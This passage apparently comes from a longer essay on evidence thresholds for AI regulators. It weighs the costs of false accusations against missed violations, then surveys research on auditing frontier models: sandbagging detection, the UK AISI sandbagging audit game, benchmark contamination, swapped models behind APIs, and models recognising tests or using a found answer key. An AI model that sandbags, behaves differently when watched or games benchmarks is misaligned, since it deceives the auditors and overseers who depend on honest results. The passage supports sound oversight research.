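When both errors cost the same, accusing the flagged developers produces 19 false accusations and misses two violators, for a total of 21 errors. Accusing nobody produces only ten errors, all of them missed violators. A single flag doesn't justify an accusation here because its likelihood ratio is 8 and the required ratio is 19. In the bottom row, even the absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.22, which is above the required 0.19. Accusing every developer, including the 173 that passed the test, therefore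 has the lowest total cost of the three policies.

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives the same formula for decisions that control future conduct, such as licensing a nuclear plant or permitting a merger. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to the release of AI models. Kaur divides the cost of deploying an unsafe model by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and uses a ratio of 100 as an illustration. At that ratio, a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from the example's base rate, the test results would need a likelihood ratio of 0.19 or lower, the same number as in the table's bottom row. Starting from even odds, as Kaur does, they would need a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower, which can take hundreds to tens of thousands of clean prompts.

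### Blackstone's ratio

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

According to *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018), the mix of errors depends on how accurately juries tell the guilty from the innocent, as well as on the threshold. Many people overlook jury accuracy and assume that a court using this threshold will make ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction.

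In the running example, suppose the scores follow the two bell curves from the first section, and the regulator accuses a developer only if its exact score makes a violation at least 91% likely. The regulator would miss about nine of the ten violators each year and falsely accuse a compliant developer about once in 25 years, which is more than 200 missed violations for every false accusation. If it averaged four independent runs of the test and kept the same threshold, it would miss about 25 violations for every false accusation.

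Kaplow doubts that such ratios are a sensible place to start. A doctor deciding whether to operate compares the benefit to a patient who has the disease with the harm to one who does not, and considers how likely the disease is. Nobody makes that decision by asking how many sick patients should go untreated to spare one healthy patient an operation. The doctor's comparison seems right for an AI regulator too. Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, and his ten-to-one ratio has no obvious bearing on whether to delay a model by a month.

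### A separate threshold for each action

The bottom row of the table looks absurd because it combines costs from different decisions. A ratio of 100 to 1 may be reasonable when the choice is between a dangerous release and a short delay. A public finding of violation harms a compliant company much more than a delay does, and may do less to keep a dangerous model off the market.

C_false and C_miss must therefore be measured for the same action. C_false is the harm of taking that action against a compliant developer, and C_miss is the harm the action would have prevented if the developer was in violation. The table uses invented figures for three actions and the example's base rate of 5%.

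| Action | Cost if the developer complied | Harm prevented if it did not | Required probability | Required likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-test | $1 million | $40 million | 2.4% | 0.48 |
| One-month hold on a release | $20 million | $60 million | 25% | 6.3 |
| Finding of violation and a fine | $100 million | $50 million | 67% | 38 |

The hold prevents the most harm here because it keeps the model away from users. A re-test helps only if the regulator acts on the result. A fine usually comes after the damage and mainly helps by discouraging future violations.

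A flag raises the probability of a violation to 30%. On these figures, that is high enough for a re-test or a hold but much too low for a fine. Without a flag, the probability is 1.2%, and the regulator should do nothing. So the regulator can treat a missed violation as far worse than an unnecessary re-test without accusing everyone.

For preliminary steps such as an investigation, Kaplow adds the cost of the step itself, which arises whether or not there was a violation. The evidence required then depends on how expensive the next step is and how much it is likely to reveal. A regulator could reasonably drop a fairly strong case if the only way forward was to search millions of documents and interview most of the staff, but pursue a weaker case that a single log file would settle.

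### What a false accusation costs

Neither error has a market price, so a regulator has to estimate the harm from each one by adding up its parts. For a false accusation, the main parts are delay, damage to the company's reputation, lost investment and lost benefits to the public.

The direct cost of leaving a finished model unused is fairly small. If a model cost $100 million to train, the order of magnitude that *Certified Safe* reported in 2024, and the company pays 10% a year for capital, a month's delay costs it about $0.8 million in financing. Lost sales could be far larger. But if customers switch to a rival's model that is nearly as good, the rival gains much of what the company loses. A regulator that acts for the public should count only the net loss.

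Users also lose the benefits of the new model during a hold. If a million people would each have gained $20 a month from it compared with the best alternative, a one-month hold costs them $20 million, which could explain the table's figure for a hold. The loss could be much larger for a model that speeds up medical research and much smaller for an incremental update.

A damaged reputation is harder to repair than a delayed release. A court can order a regulator to return a fine, but customers may still remember the accusation. Investors may not know whether the company was reckless or unlucky, so they may demand a higher return from it and from other developers that could face similar accusations. Kaplow describes a parallel in securities law, where mistaken liability can make it more expensive for honest companies to raise money.

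False accusations may also change how other compliant developers behave, just as doctors may avoid high-risk patients when they fear mistaken malpractice claims. An AI company might withhold a useful tool for finding security flaws because it resembles an attack tool. It might also stop running the internal tests most likely to produce an alarming result, which would leave the regulator with less evidence.

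Brundage and colleagues expect rigorous audits to make investors and customers more confident about frontier AI, especially for high-stakes uses. That confidence depends on people believing the results, so frequent errors in either direction would erode it. They also recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. This is probably one of the easiest ways to prevent false accusations, as long as companies can't use it to negotiate the conclusion.

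### What a missed violation costs

Most violations don't end in disaster. The cost of missing one depends on the chance that it leads to harm, the size of that harm and how much of it the regulator could have prevented:

C_miss = chance of harm × size of harm × share the action would prevent + cost of weaker deterrence

C_miss, the cost of missing a violation, varies enormously between requirements. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse such as cyberattacks, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction. Their examples of system failures include buggy code and false medical information, which are serious but usually far less harmful than a successful attack on a power grid. A regulator that used one value of C_miss for all of these would be too harsh about some violations and too lenient about others.

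For the worst harms, their probability is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose a missing safeguard could cause $100 billion of damage, a false accusation would cost $100 million, and acting would prevent all the damage. The table leaves out deterrence, and all its figures are invented.

| Chance that the violation leads to the damage | Expected cost of a miss | Probability of violation needed to act |
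|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 9% |

A hundredfold change in one estimate moves the threshold from close to the criminal standard to far below the civil one. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened. The regulator should therefore publish its estimate so that others can see which assumption produced the threshold.

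Reversibility also matters, because the harm from a missed violation may be permanent. If better evidence is likely to arrive within weeks, a regulator that waits can still permit or block the release, while one that permits it now may lose the chance to act on what it learns. This argument supports short holds that end in a decision. It weakens as the hold goes on, because some losses from delay are also permanent, such as when a patient dies before a useful model is released.

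A missed violation can also encourage other developers to break the rules. Frontier developers are few and compete closely. If one skips an expensive safeguard and still passes the audit, its competitors learn that they could save the same money.

### Drug thresholds by disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) did this kind of calculation for drug trials in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looking for the false-positive rate that minimises the expected cost of wrong decisions. They found that the best rate was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, compared with the conventional 2.5%.

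An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. Both costs are on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. To estimate how much patients lose when the regulator rejects a working drug, Montazerhodjat and Lo used the severity of the disease, which they calculated from American data on deaths and disability:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people with the disease)

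They put the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, based on the side effects of medical treatment. They assumed that, before its trial, a drug has a 50% chance of working. They also counted harm during the trial, when some patients take a useless drug with side effects or everyone waits longer for a working one. They then chose the number of patients and the threshold together to minimize the expected harm.

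The table gives some of their results. The last column applies the cost rule to their figures, ignoring the harm during the trial.

| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | Probability that the drug works needed to approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 12.5% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 41% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 58% |
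| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

For diabetes, the two errors have nearly equal costs, yet the best false-positive rate is only 1.3%. This is because the best diabetes trial has about 2,400 patients in each group, enough to make both errors rare. A pancreatic cancer trial should have only about 1,000 in each group because the patients can't wait for a larger one, so the evidence is weaker and the regulator has to accept more errors. Costs determine how probable a violation, or a drug's benefit, must be before the regulator acts, but the resulting false-positive rate also depends on how good the test is. An AI regulator therefore can't apply this study's 27.9% or 1.2% to a model evaluation.

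Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the usual limit to the costs that would justify it. A trial with a false-positive rate of 2.5% and a 90% chance of detecting a working drug would be the best design for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. Such a disease would be milder than any of the 25 leading causes of death they studied and rarer than all but one.

An AI regulator could check its standard this way. If it requires 95% certainty that a model breaks the rules before it delays the release, it is treating an unnecessary delay as 19 times as harmful as the release of a model that breaks them. If it can't defend that ratio, it should change the standard.

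In their drug study, Montazerhodjat and Lo count the harm of rejecting a working drug as the whole burden of the disease. This overstates the loss, since most drugs that work are not cures, and probably makes their thresholds too lenient, especially for the deadliest diseases. They also assume that half of all drugs work. If only one in ten did, a trial would need a likelihood ratio nine times as high to justify the same decision. But they had national statistics on how much harm each disease does, and an AI regulator would not have such statistics for violations by developers.

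### When a penalty changes behaviour

The analysis so far has treated the number of violations as fixed. That is reasonable when a regulator is deciding whether to allow the release of a particular model, but the main purpose of a penalty for past conduct is to change how companies behave in future. Kaplow argues that the threshold for penalties should depend on those changes in behaviour as well as on the probability that the accused company broke the rules.

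Suppose a regulator audits every developer each year and, unwisely, fines every flagged one $100 million. In the running example, a violator has an 80% chance of a flag and expects to pay $80 million. A compliant developer has a 10% chance and expects to pay $10 million. Breaking the rules therefore adds $70 million to a company's expected fines, and a company that cares only about money will do it only if it gains more than that. In general:

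deterrent = chance of an audit × (detection rate − false-positive rate) × fine

False accusations weaken deterrence just as missed violations do, because a company has less reason to comply if it may be penalized anyway. If the false-positive rate rose from 10% to 20%, the deterrent would drop to $60 million, the same as if the detection rate had fallen from 80% to 70%.

A very strict threshold can also weaken deterrence. With the highest threshold in the first section, the false-positive rate is 1% and the detection rate is 42%, which leaves a deterrent of only $41 million. Kaplow shows in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* that a regulator interested only in deterrence would make the gap between the two rates as large as possible. It would do this by punishing whenever the evidence is more probable under a violation than under compliance (a likelihood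 ratio above 1). In the example, such a regulator would fine about 27 compliant developers and about nine violators a year.

Kaplow considers this a misleading guide because it leaves out people who give up useful activities for fear of a mistaken penalty, an effect known as chilling. In the example, every compliant developer expects to pay $10 million a year merely for being in the industry. Some will decide that a worthwhile project no longer pays. Once the regulator takes this into account, it should punish only if

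likelihood ratio > (Chilled × Loss) ÷ (Deterred × Gain)

Deterred is the number of violations that a small rise in violators' expected penalty would prevent, and Gain is the net benefit of preventing each one. Chilled is the number of useful projects that an equal rise in compliant companies' expected penalty would stop, and Loss is the value of each project.

Suppose such a rise would prevent one violation with a net harm of $60 million and stop three useful releases worth $100 million each. The required ratio is 300 ÷ 60, or 5. A single flag, with its ratio of 8, would justify a penalty even though 70% of flagged developers are compliant. If the rise would stop ten releases instead of three, the required ratio would be about 17, and a single flag would no longer be enough.

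The base rate doesn't appear in this formula because the formula depends on how many companies would change their behaviour, not on how many are in each group. This avoids a problem with the balance of probabilities. Suppose penalties reduce the share of violators from 5% to 1%. A regulator that must be more than 50% sure now needs a likelihood ratio above 99 instead of 19. Some evidence that used to justify a penalty no longer does, so violations may become worthwhile again. Kaplow notes that this standard is circular, because it depends on a base rate that it helps to determine.

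For a similar reason, Kaplow criticises economic models that treat the costs of the two errors as constants. The cost of an additional false accusation depends on how many companies are already close to giving up, which depends on the threshold. The rule at the start of this section is therefore only an approximation when the action is a penalty. Many decisions are mixed. For example, a licensing rule for drugs affects both which drugs reach patients and which ones companies try to develop. A rule on holding back AI models would likewise affect both which models are released and which ones companies try to develop.

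A regulator of frontier AI could not estimate Chilled or Deterred with much confidence from a handful of companies, but the analysis is still useful. According to Kaplow, auditing more often and accepting weaker evidence can both strengthen deterrence. More frequent audits cost money, while accepting weaker evidence chills more useful activity. With so few developers, and a cost of perhaps $1 million for an audit lasting several months, frequent audits with a strict standard of proof for penalties look like the better choice. Higher fines can also make up for a strict standard, up to the legal maximum.

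### Objections to the cost rule

Critics can object that nobody knows the base rate. If the base rate in the example could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the ratio required at equal costs ranges from 99 down to 4, and the chance that a flagged developer is in violation ranges from 7% to 67%.

The balance of probabilities has the same problem, because a court can't say whether a violation is more likely than not without some view of how common violations are. Uncertainty about the base rate also matters less for some actions than for others. With the invented costs for the three actions, a flag justifies a re-test at every base rate in that range. At best, it only just reaches the level needed for a fine. Only the decision on the hold depends on where the true base rate falls in the range.

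When the range does matter, the regulator can compare worst cases. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, uses maximum regret to judge medical decisions based on estimated probabilities of illness. Regret is the expected cost of a choice minus the expected cost of the best choice given the true probability. Suppose each error costs one unit. If the regulator accuses a flagged developer and the base rate is 1%, its regret is 0.85. If it clears the developer and the base rate is 20%, its regret is 0.33. Clearing has the smaller maximum regret, so a regulator using this criterion would not accuse on the flag alone.

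The threshold is also hard to use when the possible harm is very large. If a missed violation could kill millions of people, C_miss may be a million times C_false, which puts the threshold at about one in a million. No realistic number of clean tests would bring a developer's probability of violation below that, so regulators would seemingly have to act against every developer.

This conclusion doesn't follow for penalties. If the regulator fines all developers, violators and compliant companies pay the same, so the fines deter nobody. Fining everyone would also prevent little of the feared harm, so most of that harm doesn't belong in C_miss for fines.

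A small probability of disaster can justify a hold or a refusal of permission, and Kaplow accepts that a regulator may be right to refuse a nuclear plant's licence on that basis. If legislators believe that every frontier model carries a comparable risk, they should debate a general halt openly instead of introducing one through an audit threshold that no company can meet. They would also have to count the benefits they were giving up, which could be very large. When estimates on both sides could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the formula doesn't yield a usable threshold, but a regulator can still use it to work out what someone would have to believe about the costs to support a proposed threshold.

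Fairness is harder to account for in this calculation. Under the cost rule, a regulator could fine a company that was 91% likely to be innocent if the benefit to everyone else was large enough. The regulator might not even need evidence about that company. If 190 of the 200 developers had broken the rules, the odds that an untested one had too would be 19 to 1, and the regulator could fine it without a test if both errors had equal costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that legal theorists have criticised probabilistic accounts of proof since Laurence Tribe did so in 1971. Some hold that a high probability alone is never enough for legal proof.

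A defender of the rule could add the unfairness to C_false. That raises the threshold, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh the unfairness, which is what critics object to. Kaplow takes social welfare as the objective, so he would not treat fairness to the accused as a separate limit.

A better reply is to limit which decisions the rule applies to. A re-test or a short hold is a precaution, and a regulator can justify it by expected costs, much as a health authority can quarantine travellers who are probably well. A finding of violation is a statement that the company broke the rules, and the regulator should make it only if it believes this on evidence about that company. The regulator could therefore use costs to raise the standard of proof for a fine above the balance of probabilities, but never to lower it below that. A flagged developer with a 30% chance of being in violation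 might then face a hold but not a fine, even if the fine would have deterred enough violations by others to outweigh the harm of a mistaken penalty.

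## Measuring how often tests of frontier models are wrong

A regulator can apply the cost rule only if it knows how often its tests are wrong. The rates in the invented example, where a test flags 80% of violators and 10% of compliant developers, were assumed. For real tests of frontier models, someone has to measure both rates, and the measurements so far are few and rough.

### Calibrating a test on known models

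An auditor measures a test's false-positive rate by running it on models known to comply and counting how many it flags. Running the same test on models that researchers have built to break the rule gives its detection rate. Both counts come from a limited number of models, so the auditor should report an interval for each rate as well as a single figure.

If a test flags none of 171 honest models, then by the rule of three its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.75%. Supporting a claim of one false flag per thousand honest models would take about 3,000 honest models without a flag. Similarly, if a test catches all ten of the violating models it is tried on, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 69% to 100%.

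Repeating the test on the same models does little to narrow these intervals. A thousand runs on one honest model show how much its results vary, but an auditor testing a new model needs to know how much honest models differ from each other. Testing closely related models adds little for the same reason. If so many of the 171 models were versions of one another that together they gave only as much information as 60 independent models, the upper bound would be 5%.

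The detection rate also depends on how researchers built the violating models. A test may detect every model that follows a crude instruction to cheat but miss one that learned to cheat during training.

An auditor can check some procedures without any known models by planting a known effect in the data. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) did this for a procedure that looks for the kinds of question on which a model makes unusually many errors. They first shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern. The procedure still confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of the shuffled datasets, depending on which of three audits they copied. They then simulated data in which one kind of question produced more errors. When the difference was 15 percentage points, the procedure confirmed it less than 10% of the time. In the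 worst of the three audits, it was more likely to report a false pattern (8.5%) than to confirm that real one (3.8%).

### Spotting improbable answers

Several of the best-measured tests look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation by a model or its developer. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues adapted a method that examiners use to find people who cheat or answer carelessly (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026). They collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They built the sandbagging test from 196 harmful requests in one benchmark, HarmBench, and calibrated it on the 171 models with scored answers to those requests.

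Item response theory gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. On HarmBench, a model passes a question by refusing the request, so "ability" means strictness. The probability of a pass is

P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose a hypothetical model has an ability of 1 and answers two questions, each with a discrimination of 1.5, whose difficulties are −1 and 3. The model should pass the easy question about 95% of the time and the hard one about 5%. It should fail the easy question and pass the hard one only about 0.2% of the time. A person-fit score combines this kind of evidence across all the questions to measure how improbable the whole pattern of answers is for a model of that ability. A model can therefore have an ordinary total score and a very improbable pattern.

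Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then made models look safer than they were by telling them, in the instructions that precede a conversation, that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received the instruction for every request, some only for the type of harm they handled worst, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The table combines results for three wordings of the instruction and gives exact 95% intervals calculated from the published counts.

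| When the model sandbagged | Runs flagged | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its weakest type of harm | 28 of 31 | 90% | 74% to 98% |
| After a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 97% | 83% to over 99% |
| On every request | 11 of 31 | 35% | 19% to 55% |

Selective sandbagging stands out because the model refuses difficult requests of one kind while still answering easier ones of another. A model that sandbags uniformly, by being extra cautious about everything, looks like an honest but strict model. The detection rate for uniform sandbagging also varied with the wording of the instruction, from 18% for a plain instruction and 20% for one that gave the model a cautious persona to 70% for one that offered an incentive. Each figure comes from only 10 or 11 runs, so the true rate behind the 70% could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

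The researchers set the false-positive rate at 10% by placing the cutoff so that it flagged the lowest-scoring tenth of the 171 ordinary models. They call this a "policy choice" about how many genuine models an auditor would re-examine needlessly. Another auditor could move the cutoff and accept a different detection rate. Even at this cutoff, the false-positive rate on new models could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%, if the 171 models are independent.

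The real uncertainty is probably larger, since many of the models are related. Alibaba's Qwen family supplied 36 of the full set of 192. Most of the models from the largest American developers are older or smaller ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, so the rate for the newest frontier models could be different. The calibration also assumes that the ordinary models answered honestly. If some of them were already more careful during tests, their improbable patterns would have lowered the cutoff and made similar behaviour harder to detect.

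A second test catches most uniform sandbagging by comparing a model's ability on 40 questions with an earlier estimate. It flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including all those with the plain and persona wordings that person-fit had missed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of every type of sandbagging. But flagging a model whenever either test is positive can only raise the false-positive rate above 10%. The second test also needs an earlier estimate made when the model was not sandbagging, which a regulator would not have if the model had sandbagged since its first evaluation.

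These conditions also favour detection, since the models sandbagged because they were prompted to, and nobody had trained them to hide it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be easier to catch than ones that scheme and that their experiments don't show whether the tests would work on a model trained to evade them.

### The sandbagging audit game

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment with more determined opposition. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team trained five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed on at least one evaluation unless a hidden trigger unlocked their full ability. The trigger let the referee confirm that the ability was there. The other three did not sandbag,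 but two of these had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. The blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had trained them.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

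| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In each phase it caught one of the two sandbaggers. It accused all three honest models in the first phase, declaring only Cedar, a sandbagger, fit for release, and it accused two honest models in the second. The probabilities of sandbagging it reported are probably exaggerated, because it could win only by giving sandbaggers at least 90% and honest models at most 50%.

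The false accusation against Yew is the most worrying. Yew was a copy of the small model the blue team had been given as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so they treated its ordinary mistakes as suspicious. An auditor of a frontier developer could easily make the same error with a new model that is simply worse than expected.

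In an easier trial game with cruder sandbaggers and no distracting habits, the blue team also caught one of two sandbaggers but accused none of the three honest models. An auditor who used the trial game to estimate the false-positive rate in the final game would have badly underestimated it.

Taylor and colleagues tried ten methods, some of them only after the game, when they already knew the answers.

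| Methods | Results |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, varying prompts, asking the model to predict what its user would write | Missed a sandbagger that closely imitated a weaker model; honest models often looked just as suspicious |
| Two kinds of probe, which look for signs of deception or sandbagging in internal activity | Picked out Cedar on many tasks, but not Oak; odd habits in honest models caused false alarms |
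| Adding noise to the model, breaking its activity into interpretable features | Some promising signs, but no reliable way to separate sandbaggers from honest models |
| Training on one correct example from the same evaluation | Restored the full performance of both sandbaggers; also raised some honest models' scores |
| Training on a different evaluation | Exposed Cedar but not Oak, which sandbagged on only one |
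| Training the model not to refuse requests | Restored neither sandbagger's performance |

Training on a correct example exposed Cedar because Cedar could already do the tasks and needed little training to stop hiding this. But honest models may also have unused abilities, perhaps because they misunderstand the format of a question. After the same training, Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The blue team also kept the trained version with the largest gain, which would tend to favour lucky results and make honest models look more as if they had been hiding abilities.

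The size of the gain doesn't show how much a model was hiding, either. In a later experiment, training raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by about 35 points, but the hidden trigger raised it by only 13.

A regulator wouldn't need to tell the two kinds of gain apart if the rule concerns what a model is capable of. It could act on the score after training without showing that anyone concealed anything. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend training to remove possible sandbagging for now, while research on detecting it continues. A charge that a developer deceived its auditor would still require proof of where the gain came from.

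Training a model to stop sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, also has limits. In its results summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute notes that it is hard to supply a perfect example for a messy, open-ended task. Outside evaluators also often lack permission to train the model. A model might cooperate during training but continue to underperform elsewhere.

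A contest with five models is too small to produce usable error rates. A team that accuses all three honest models could have a true false-positive rate anywhere between 29% and 100%. Both sandbaggers also came from the same original model, and there was only one blue team. Real sandbaggers could be easier to catch if they had to reason openly about when to underperform, or harder if they adapted to the auditor. The experiment does show that a capable team can be confidently wrong even after 160 person-hours.

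Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is not a reliable test. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to five ordinary models. Three denied everything, but one falsely confessed on three questions and another on six. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) proposes checking how a model's answers are distributed across the option positions in multiple-choice tests, but warns against using this as the sole indicator.

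### Contaminated benchmarks

A model can also look better than it is because its training data included the test questions. This is called benchmark contamination, and it could help a model pass a safety test from memory. Auditors usually can't search a developer's training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour, such as unusually high probabilities for the exact wording of a question.

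Existing tests for whether a model was trained on benchmark questions are unreliable. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found that 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%, gave the correct answer. One method raised false alarms when the suspect questions differed in style or subject from the comparison questions, because it counted that difference as evidence of memorization. Another had too little statistical power because it was designed for training datasets, which contain far more items than benchmarks do. A third could give only a rough idea of where a model's data came from.

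Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, explain when such a test can work. Let α be the share of benchmark questions that the model saw in training, and let e be the gap between its average scores on seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. For a false-positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, the auditor needs roughly

number of questions = (2.49 ÷ (α × e))²

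If e is 1 and the model saw 10% of the questions, the auditor needs about 620 questions to detect the contamination. If the model saw only 5%, the auditor needs about 2,500. With the 196 HarmBench questions in the person-fit study, the auditor could expect to detect contamination only if it affected at least 18% of them.

In an experiment with one small model, e was about 1 when the training data contained exact copies of the questions with their answers. The signal was weaker for paraphrases and indistinguishable from zero when the data contained only the answers. If contamination leaves no trace in the model's behaviour, using more questions would not reliably reveal it.

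Shihab and colleagues also found that their formula was too optimistic for small audits. In all nine settings that passed their data checks, the test's detection rate was between 1% and 74%, clearly below the planned 80%. Simulating the exact test in advance led to detection rates of 79% to 92% in eight of these settings, and in the ninth it correctly gave no recommended sample size.

To run these calculations, an auditor needs two comparable sets of questions, one that the model saw in training and one that it didn't. Shihab and colleagues point out that an outside auditor of a closed model generally can't get them. A regulator could require the developer to set aside a random share of suitable questions before training and let the auditor verify that it did. Without both sets, the auditor cannot say how much contamination the test would have missed.

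### A swapped model behind an interface

Auditors often query a model through an API, which returns answers but doesn't show which model produced them. A developer could therefore give the auditor one model and its customers another. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts a similar case. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a leaderboard that compares models head to head. That version briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different one to the public. LMArena said that Meta had interpreted its policy differently than LMArena expected, and it changed the policy.

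A complete swap is fairly easy to detect if the auditor has answers from the genuine model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compared such answers with 250 new ones from each suspect interface. Across 240 pairings of 16 models, the results for swapped models were clearly separate from those for genuine ones, even when both models came from the same family. But 16 genuine models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because even with no false alarms the upper bound on that rate would be about 17%.

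Partial swaps are harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines a provider that sends 10% of requests to a different model. With 200 requests, the test detected this between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model family and the set of prompts. The researchers set a 10% limit on false alarms, and the highest rate for any genuine interface was 6.9%. They note that a test could meet such a limit by flagging nothing, so a regulator should ask for the detection rate whenever someone quotes a low false-alarm rate.

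Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried to identify models from their answers to 500 preselected questions, and recognised 13 of 14 distinct models. They had to allow for models giving different answers when asked the same question again. The typical model disagreed with its own earlier results on 2.8% of questions under one scoring method and 25% under another. An auditor who used the first figure as a baseline for the second method would wrongly conclude that many models had been swapped.

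One interface's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 34% of questions, though chance would explain only 2%. Something had changed under the same model name. This change is a good reason to ask the provider for an explanation, but it doesn't prove deception, because providers also change their hardware or compress models to save money.

### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements assume that a violating model behaves in the audit much as it did in the calibration, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a software benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. Models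 don't always mention that they recognise a test. In one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned it in about 9% of transcripts.

Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggest that recognising a test can change what a model does. The model engaged in more covert behaviour when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and less when they introduced such reasoning.

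In the running example, suppose that half of the violating models recognise the test and behave like compliant ones during it. The test then flags only 10% of that half, so the detection rate falls from 80% to 45%, and the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 8 to 4.5. The chance that an unflagged developer is in violation rises from 1.2% to 3.1%. An auditor who calibrated the test on models that did not recognise it would still report a detection rate of 80%.

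A model's recognition that it is being tested can also lead to a false accusation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for measuring this recognition, notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions have no consequences. Recognition can inflate capability scores too. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

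More runs of the same test don't solve this problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal a gap between a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use. If an auditor averages equally over the two settings, a model that always behaves safely in tests and never in ordinary use scores 50%, the same as a model that behaves safely half the time in both. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned so often that it was being tested.

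### Comparing tests with ordinary use

Road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating because they measured the same cars outside the laboratory. Ferrara proposes treating AI models in a similar way, and borrows the term "defeat device" from emissions law. By his definition, a model has a defeat device if it changes its behaviour in response to something in the input that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, nobody has disclosed the change, and the change makes the test result look better. This excludes safety filters that openly refuse suspicious requests and models that merely do worse on unfamiliar questions.

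The definition doesn't require intent, so it covers a mechanism that emerged in training as well as one that a developer installed. That would fit a strict liability rule. A developer could then break the rule without knowing it, which is a reason to investigate before imposing a large fine.

To look for a defeat device, the auditor keeps the task the same and changes one kind of clue at a time. Ferrara suggests five kinds: the form of the prompt, technical information such as the interface, the apparent identity of the user, the overall mix of requests, and signs of monitoring. If the model's behaviour changes sharply with one kind of clue and hardly at all with the others, the auditor can investigate that kind further. The method works through an ordinary API, but it can miss a model that responds to a kind of clue not on the list. Ferrara presents it as a research proposal and has not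 yet tested it, so it has no measured error rates.

The number of requests an auditor needs depends mostly on the size of the gap between the model's rates of rule-breaking in tests and in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks a rule on 5% of requests in a test and 25% in ordinary use. With about 50 requests in each setting, the auditor would detect the difference roughly 90% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5%. If the rate in ordinary use were 6%, the auditor would need about 8,900 requests in each setting to achieve the same detection and false-positive rates.

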